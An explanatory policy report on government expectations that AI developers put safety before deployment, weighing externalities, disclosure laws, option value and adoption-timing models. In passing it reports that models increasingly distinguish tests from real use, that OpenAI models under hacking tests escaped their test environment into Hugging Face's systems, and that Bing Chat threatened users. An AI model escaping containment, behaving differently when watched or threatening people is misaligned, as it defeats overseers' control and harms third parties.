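# Can a government get AI developers to put safety first before the benefits are proven?

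## What it means for a government to expect safety first

Companies that build artificial intelligence largely decide for themselves how much to test a new model before releasing it to the public. Since the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments have tried to influence that decision by making public requests, collecting promises and, in a few places, passing laws. This report uses "expectation" to mean any signal from a government about how developers should behave, from a request in a speech to a legal duty with penalties.

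The expectations fall mainly on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments want them to increase their safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power they commit, and the delays they accept, to reduce harm from their systems. Delays count because a developer forgoes sales of a finished model while testing it.

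Governments have to form these expectations early, with little evidence. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Why a developer may spend too little

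Every company has some reason to make its products safe, since accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. The economic case for government involvement is that these reasons are too weak.

Part of the weakness comes from externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the company that causes them. When somebody uses an AI system to make a fake sexual image of a real person, the harm falls on the victim, who was never a customer. In an invented example, one more month of testing would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm, $4 million of which would otherwise have come back to the developer through lawsuits and lost sales. The test would leave society $20 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off, so the developer would skip it even if nobody at the company were careless or wicked.

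A developer may also capture only part of the benefit of its safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training before it bargains with each agency over the fee. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, but the developer gets only a share of that gain after paying for all of its own training. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition tends to push the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The analysis covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes.

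Competition also puts pressure on developers, because a company that holds back a model for further tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Anthropic has publicly acknowledged this problem. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that the company would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier did the same in a way that others could verify. A developer can therefore keep going even if it believes that everyone should slow down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a related problem with safety research, which has large upfront costs while much of the benefit goes to competitors who paid nothing for it. Similarly, one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company at fault would bear only part of that loss.

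Buyers mostly cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that if customers cannot learn how likely a product is to fail, or how badly, a company has an incentive to under-invest in making it safer. Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. But even they do not fully know how safe their models are. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give robust numerical assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

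The argument so far is mostly theory. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it reasoned from economic principles and from other industries. It also said that fear of losing users' trust might, over the long run, outweigh the short-term pressure to hurry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds considerable reason to expect too little care over catastrophic accidents that harm people beyond a product's users, and far less reason to expect it over small, frequent product failures. This is plausible, because a chatbot that makes mistakes every day keeps losing customers, whereas a rare disaster gives a company no such regular correction. The case for government involvement is therefore strongest for catastrophic accidents, on which there is the least data.

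### The kinds of expectation

Expectations differ chiefly in what a developer risks by ignoring them. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Expectation | What the developer has to do | What it risks otherwise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public request | Nothing binding | Bad publicity, official displeasure | The United States executive order of June 2026 |
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a public promise to a government | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty | The promises of 16 developers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 |
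| Disclosure law | Publish or report its safety practices | Fines | California's SB 53 |
| Liability | Compensate the people its product harms | Damages in court | Ordinary tort law, which already covers AI companies |
| Approval regime | Give a public authority evidence that it accepts before any sale | No sales at all | Drug approval |

A disclosure law doesn't set how safe a model must be, so a company could in principle comply by publishing an honest account of weak precautions. A safety floor goes further by setting a minimum level of safety that a regulator requires, and an approval regime is one way to enforce it. At least one developer, Anthropic, thinks governments should go beyond disclosure. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state disclosure laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

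The ranking is rough. Liability ranks high because damages can be large, but its force depends on whether victims can trace the harm to someone, and with AI the responsibility may be spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it and the user. The European Union's Code of Practice belongs in two rows, since companies sign it voluntarily but use it to comply with a binding law. Some signals offer rewards instead of threats. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and a presidential medal.

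### Who must show what, and when

In most markets, a company can sell a new product without asking permission, and anyone who thinks it is dangerous has to make that case to a court or regulator afterwards. When a government expects safety first, the developer has to make the case that its product is safe before releasing it.

The phrase "before the benefits are proven" describes what is known at the time. Nobody knows how much a new model will help doctors or programmers until they have used it for a while, and its harms are just as uncertain. A developer that waits gives up uncertain gains, for itself and its users, to reduce an uncertain danger. It does not normally have to prove the gains too, although drug makers must show that a drug works.

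The most a developer could be required to show is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear regulators can state the acceptable risk as a number. AI developers usually cannot, so they write conditional rules into a safety framework, a published document that describes which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model shows them. For example, a company might commit to tightening security and monitoring use in real time if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

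Who carries the burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers that, in 2025, applied stronger safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out that it had crossed one of their danger thresholds. Under the ordinary market rule, they would have gone ahead as before.

Safety checks are usually due by release, but that may be too late. Developers run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, and a model can do damage during testing. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. A check at release would not have prevented this.

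### Did anything change, why, and did it help?

People who claim that an expectation "worked" tend to conflate three questions: whether developers changed what they do, whether the expectation caused the change, and whether the systems became safer.

Safety frameworks show that developers can change what they do without it being clear that a government caused the change or that it reduced risk. Twelve developers published frameworks after the Seoul summit, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how those documents change over time. Whether the summit caused this is less clear, because several developers had been publishing such frameworks since 2023, before the summit. A framework makes a model less likely to help a criminal only if the company follows it and its safeguards work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how the new disclosure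 laws had affected companies' practices or actual risk.

Systems may also become safer without any government involvement, because a safer technique happens to make a better product.

### What there is to measure

To find out whether developers changed anything, a researcher needs some measure of effort, and the better measures are the scarcer ones.

The most obvious way to define putting safety first is by spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Checking whether a developer meets that target would require a published safety budget. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is an unusually direct attempt at openness. Its three measurements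 cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, but not safety spending or safety staff. Safety staff would be hard to count anyway, because an engineer who teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may well work on a product team.

Computing power, or compute, is the measure that developers have begun to report. Anthropic's reason for tracking it, as Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company, is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The figures so far are few and do not fit together:

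- In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Arbel writes that the team later had only 1 to 2 percent.
- Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).
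- In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers.

The first number is a share of a stock of chips, the second is a share of one week's research compute, excluding compute used to serve customers, and the third is a surcharge on certain jobs. Because they measure different things, they can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

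More compute also may not bring proportionally more safety. For the sake of calculation, Gan's model assumes that half of what a company learns about safety takes no dedicated compute (it comes, say, from studying models already in use) and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Under these assumptions, doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

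It is also hard to define what counts as safety work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both less toxic and more useful, and a company under pressure to raise its safety share has a strong incentive to label such work "safety". In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would prevent this kind of relabelling. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and chose to err towards counting doubtful work as capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures checked by an independent auditor. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its numbers.

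Testing time would be a good measure of delay, and companies tend to disclose it when they announce a stoppage. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported a two-week halt to one type of training on its newest models and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Test results are easier to find because developers commonly publish them alongside a new model.

That leaves documents, which researchers study most because they can get them. Safety frameworks are public and free, and outsiders can score them against a common list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did this on a large scale, covering over 100 pages of frameworks and giving more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. Two researchers gave the first scores and two more checked them for consistency. Such scores are a poor stand-in for effort because, as the paper's list of limitations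 explains, they underrate a company with careful habits and thin paperwork and overrate one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. A company gives up much less by writing a promise than by delaying a product. Disclosure laws make frameworks even less informative, because once a law requires companies to publish one, doing so shows compliance with that requirement and hardly anything about testing or staff.

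### What would have happened anyway

Even with a perfect measure of developers' effort, researchers would not know whether the government's expectation caused it. They would have to estimate what developers would have done without the expectation, because nobody can observe that.

Volvo, for example, made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American federal law required seat belts in new passenger cars, so the law had nothing to do with Volvo's decision. Ford had offered belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from them, so the law may have mattered a great deal for Ford. An inspector checking new cars just after the law took effect would have recorded both companies as complying, despite this difference.

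With enough companies, a researcher could compare those a rule covers with those it does not, or look at what each was doing before the rule. But there are perhaps a dozen or two frontier AI companies, they watch each other closely, and most of them hear from the same governments at the same time.

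## The argument that safety should come before deployment

The argument for putting safety before deployment starts from two premises: some harms cannot be undone, and people learn more about a new system over time. When a harm would be permanent and better information is coming, society may therefore gain by waiting. A third premise is that developers do not bear all the damage, which gives them less reason to wait.

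Economists worked out the core of this argument in the 1970s while studying land use. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a stretch of wilderness that its owner might build on. An owner who leaves it wild this year can still build next year, but nobody can turn a housing estate back into old forest. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they have an extra reason to wait. Economists call the value of that extra information "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

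### Release now or wait a year

Suppose a developer has finished an AI system that will be useful for the next 20 years. If the system is safe, it will bring society $10 billion a year, or $200 billion in all. If it is harmful, it will do $400 billion of irreparable damage. There is a 5 percent chance that it is harmful, and a year of testing would show for certain whether it is.

- Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 400 = 170.
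- Waiting a year is worth 0.95 × 190 + 0.05 × 0 = 180.5, because a safe system loses one year of use and a harmful one never comes out.

Waiting is therefore better by 10.5. The two choices are equal when the chance of harm, p, is about 2.4 percent, because the benefits lost by waiting a year, 10 × (1 − p), then equal the harm avoided, 400 × p. At 5 percent, the tests will find nothing in 19 cases out of 20, and the developer will then be able to complain, correctly, that the system could have been released a year earlier. Waiting will still have been a good decision, just as buying fire insurance is a good decision even if the house doesn't burn down.

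Changing one premise at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Case, at a 5 percent chance of harm | Release now | Wait a year | Waiting is better if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 170 | 180.5 | 2.4% |
| The year of testing reveals nothing | 170 | 160.5 | Never |
| Withdrawing the system after a year limits the harm to 20 | 189 | 180.5 | 33% |
| The developer decides, and bears a tenth of the harm | 188 | 180.5 | 20% |

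If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting only postpones the same gamble. But even imperfect tests can make the wait worthwhile. If they never flag a safe system as harmful, they need to detect a harmful one only about half the time. It is unclear whether today's tests do that well. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

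The example also assumes that a system's dangers will become known before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this assumption for AI, arguing that people learn about harms largely through use.

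A delay may also do little good unless somebody works on safety during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long that work might take if a regulator capped the monthly risk of losing control of AI. In the paper's scenario, the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety. The estimate rests on forecasters' judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the research were much less productive than assumed, a delay of a year or two would not be enough. Models already in use would also remain a danger during any pause.

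The last row of the table shows the externality. A developer that receives all the benefits but expects to pay for only 40 of the 400 in harm would release the system unless the chance of harm exceeded 20 percent. Between 2.4 and 20 percent, it would release the system even though society would be better off if it didn't. This difference arises because the developer bears a smaller share of the harm than it receives of the benefit. If it also received only a tenth of the benefit, it would make the same choice as society. The two shares are most likely to differ in a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

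### A model of gradual adoption

The example has one system and one decision. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the reasoning to a whole economy in which every industry must decide when to switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

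If the disaster comes, some of the industries using the new technology can go back to the old one, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. An industry that can't go back suffers damage every year, and the damage grows as the technology becomes more capable.

In slightly simplified notation, an industry should switch as soon as

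N − O > m × s × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1) × N/(r − h)]

Here O and N are the industry's annual output with the old and new technologies, which improve at rates g and h. The chance of a disaster in the coming year is m, the chance of being stuck is s, and r is the rate at which society discounts the future. The damage, d, is expressed as a multiple of the industry's output. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss, which combines the permanent loss of the old technology's output with the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

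The left side of the condition grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and m shrinks as disaster-free years pass. Industries with little potential for damage meet the condition early and dangerous ones much later, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually. If every industry switched at once and the disaster came, many would be stuck with the new technology.

For an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half the industries using the technology would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20 percent has fallen to about 8 percent. Solving the condition with these numbers gives the share of industries that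 should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The better a technology is, the more slowly it should spread, except in the early years. One reason is that its damage grows with its capabilities, so being stuck with it is worse. The other is that most of its value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of it.

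The size of this effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 if it improves by 3.8 percent, because 3.8 percent is so close to the discount rate of 4 percent. The direction of the effect depends on the damage being large and growing. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also includes a version where the damage stays fixed as the technology improves. In that version, faster improvement calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The same reversal occurs in industries where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman think growing damage fits AI better, since a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. That seems right for deliberate misuse, but it is less obvious for ordinary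 mistakes, which may become rarer as models improve.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are not reliable forecasts. The initial 20 percent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and no data support the assumption that half the industries would be stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and urge caution in interpreting it. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however few industries use the technology. Waiting would look less attractive if society learned mainly from use. They note that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse directly.

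### Why one rule for every industry falls short

Companies in the model switch too early because they count only the damage that falls on themselves. In one of the paper's illustrations, the damage companies count is the square root of the true figure, so if an industry would do damage worth four times its output, its companies count only twice its output. With the slower of the two technologies, about 92 percent of industries would then have switched after 30 years, when only 29 percent should have.

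A tax on using the new technology could correct this if each industry paid its own rate, equal to the expected damage it ignores. Setting those rates would take detailed knowledge of every industry. A single rate is simpler, but it can only delay adoption, not change which industries adopt first. This matters when the industries most dangerous to society have the least to lose themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. If all industries were like this, the best single tax would keep them all from adopting the technology until a certain date, then let them all adopt it at once.

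They propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which the most dangerous industries may not use the technology until a set date and the rest choose freely. This can improve the order in which industries adopt the technology, and combining it with a tax works better than either measure alone. The regulator still has to know roughly which uses are dangerous. The European Union's AI Act similarly puts stricter rules on uses it lists as high-risk, such as running critical infrastructure.

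Holding back a frontier model until it passes a single safety check delays harmless uses along with dangerous ones, because the same model goes to travel agencies and power companies. But rules for particular industries would do nothing about a person at home who asks a model for help with a weapon, so a check on the model itself makes most sense for dangers of that kind.

### How much evidence to demand

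Governments rarely have a figure as exact as 5 percent for the chance of harm. They therefore face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and acting late, perhaps only after the harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises partly because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to write and put into effect.

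In the 200/400 example, waiting was worthwhile above a 2.4 percent chance of harm. A government that acted only when harm was more likely than not would allow the release of a system with a 40 percent chance of being harmful, even though the expected value of releasing it is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 400 = −40. A high standard of proof therefore favours release, although it may sound neutral.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this happens in practice. The paper responds to several calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they think the existing evidence is skewed towards certain conclusions.

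Evidence of harm is incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they find openly offensive statements about a group more readily than subtle prejudice in a model's choice of words. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and that record had helped engineers to discount the warnings.

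Casper and colleagues also point to industries that asked for more proof to delay regulation, above all tobacco and fossil fuels. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers behind a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

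The history of tobacco and fossil fuels shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but it is weaker support for the idea that AI regulators are demanding too much of it. The warnings in both cases proved right, and a fair test would also count warnings that proved wrong. There was also a good deal of evidence against smoking by the mid-1960s, whereas nobody has data on an AI catastrophe. An undisclosed tie is a reason to read an argument more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

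The paper's recommendations are more modest than its rhetoric. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 goals include registering the most capable models with a government, reporting serious incidents, letting outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 and the United Kingdom one. These recommendations support passing disclosure laws before the evidence is available, but they lend much less support to an approval regime.

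People who distrust early regulation can accept much of this argument. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject a strict rule that developers must prove a system harmless before building it, arguing that regulation can do more harm than the danger it addresses. Rules are also hard to remove, and governments have been poor at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. But they want governments to spend heavily now on expert staff, secure testing and access to information. Building these takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

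### Harm that can and cannot be undone

The case for waiting weakens quickly when harm can be stopped. In the example, if withdrawing the system after a year limits the damage to 20, releasing it at once is better unless the chance of harm exceeds a third. With even odds that withdrawal works, the threshold is about 4.5 percent, so at a 5 percent chance of harm, waiting and releasing are almost equally good. In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, the whole expected loss is multiplied by s, the chance of being stuck. If s is zero, the condition implies that an industry should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one, however great the potential damage.

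That result is too strong to apply in practice because it relies on the assumption that an industry escapes all damage by switching back. Withdrawing a system prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. A government therefore has to ask whether anyone could stop the system, and how much damage it could do before they did.

The argument for putting safety first is much stronger for some releases than for others, even when the model is the same. It is often weaker for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can change it or switch it off and most of its mistakes are small. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up that control. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Systems that customers have built into their own operations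 fall between these cases, because switching them off is possible but disruptive. Even a hosted model could do permanent damage before anyone could withdraw it, for example by helping someone release a dangerous virus.

The argument also leaves room for measures other than a ban until testing is complete. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns by waiting and by expanding its use of a technology, and that cannot reverse an expansion. In the model, a regulator who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case should cap how far the company may expand in each period and raise the cap as reassuring information comes in. A developer might offer a new AI system to a few thousand users before a few million. The model assumes that harm grows with scale, so a staged release would do little against a danger that a single user could cause.

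Irreversibility can also be an argument against regulation. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the damage it is meant to prevent. A one-year delay with a fixed end is fairly easy to abandon if the danger turns out not to be real, though the benefits lost that year cannot be recovered. A licensing agency, with its own staff and companies used to its rules, would be much harder to undo.

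## The argument that delaying benefits has costs

While a developer tests a finished system, nobody else gets to use it. In the earlier example, a year of testing costs society $10 billion whenever the system turns out to be safe, which happens 19 times out of 20. That loss could represent patients who die before a treatment arrives, workers who miss a rise in income, or power companies that go without a better defence against hackers. Few of them will know what they missed, so they complain less than the victims of a faulty product.

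Some harms appear only after many people have started using a system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Altman has a commercial interest in releasing products, but some economists reach a similar conclusion.

### How good a test must be

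In the earlier example, waiting a year was worth 180.5 and releasing at once was worth 170, on the assumption that the tests would catch every harmful system. Suppose instead that they catch only a share, c, of harmful systems and never flag a safe one. A harmful system that slips through does its full 400 of damage a year later, so waiting is worth

0.95 × 190 − 0.05 × (1 − c) × 400 = 160.5 + 20c

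This is more than 170 only if c exceeds 47.5 percent. The required share falls as the chance that the system is harmful rises, from 81 percent at a 3 percent chance to 22.5 percent at a 10 percent chance.

False alarms greatly increase the share of harmful systems that the tests must catch. If the tests also flag 5 percent of safe systems, and the developer abandons every flagged system, the tests must catch 93 percent of the harmful ones for waiting to be worthwhile. In practice a developer would investigate an alarm and perhaps repair the system, so the true requirement would be lower.

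### Harms that appear only in use

Testing before release will probably catch few of the harms from some AI systems. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory testing works when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as outside it, and works less well when the result depends on how people react. For example, a test can show that a chatbot writes a passable school essay, but not whether pupils will lose motivation or learn more from having a personal tutor, because that depends on how millions of pupils and teachers change their habits.

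Gans builds this into a model with two periods. In each period a planner, meaning a government that wants the best for society, decides what share x of possible uses to allow. Full use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts out believing that the technology is harmful with probability p. If it is, the chance that the damage comes to light in the first period equals x, so wider use teaches more. If no damage appears, the probability of harm falls to

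p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + (1 − p)]

This formula separates Gans's argument from Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting, in which wider use does not speed up learning. Replacing x with a constant gives their version, which Gans calls "lab learning". The constant is the share of harmful systems that a laboratory would catch, the same quantity as c above. A planner can learn by waiting in their version, but in Gans's, a planner who allows no use learns nothing and faces the same choice a year later.

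The table illustrates the share of uses that the planner should allow in the first period when b is 1, d is 3, and the planner counts the second period at 90 percent of the first. Two formulas in the paper's conference draft contain algebra slips, so these figures are calculated directly from its payoffs.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody learns anything | People learn from use and can stop | People learn from use but can't stop |
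|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 40 percent chance of harm, for example, using the technology loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). But the planner then knows whether it is safe, and the 60 percent chance of using a safe technology in the second period is worth 0.54. Trying the technology therefore gains 0.34 on average overall, despite the expected loss in the first period. If people can't stop using the technology, learning from use makes an optimistic planner hold back a little and a mildly pessimistic one try it on a limited scale.

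Laboratory testing before release would still be better if the tests were good enough. With the same numbers, keeping the technology off the market during testing is worth more than 0.34 if the laboratory catches over 72 percent of harmful systems. Gans's result therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, which is an empirical question, and he recommends finding ways to improve them.

The model also favours learning from use, because in it a single period of full use always reveals the damage. If it did so only half the time, the gain of 0.34 would become a loss of 0.02. The model is therefore a poor fit for slow harms, and for harms that people recognise but do little about. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.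 He considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, but leaves aside catastrophes, for which the case for waiting is strongest.

Recent history gives the argument some support. In 2023, public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the call now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, three years without significant harm would not prove that the pause was a bad idea in 2023. The incident also happened during a test, so at least some dangers can be discovered without a public release.

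### Income and longer lives

The cost of a delay depends on how much people would value the benefits. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes an extreme case, in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for every year of use. (He made up the 1 percent for illustration.)

Society should keep using such an AI as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. Continuing therefore makes sense, because the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption a year and the gain is 10 percent. But a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption as people get richer, so society should stop once it is worth ten years of consumption.

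How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would grow 55-fold, and the chance of extinction during that time would be one in three. If extra income loses value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, society should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the expected loss is already 12 percent at the outset, so society should never start.

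In another version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how fast extra income loses value. When γ is about 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and when γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much income grows.

| What the AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
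|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same growth, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite income, and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite income justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and at γ = 2 it would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. People who disagree about AI may therefore disagree more about whether it will cure diseases than about how dangerous it is.

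These are very high risks to accept, partly because Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing, would accept less risk.

The calculation compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but a government that asks for tests only postpones the benefits. An AI that halved the death rate would save about one person in 200 each year. Counting deaths alone, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had failed to find the best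 pause overall, and that in some cases pausing was best after all.

### Deaths during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon.

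In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent, since 0.03 × 1,400 is about 40. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent. People would not necessarily accept either risk. Bostrom observes that few would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

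He then assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time and asks how long to wait. The selected results below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are for people who value all future years of life equally.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
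| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

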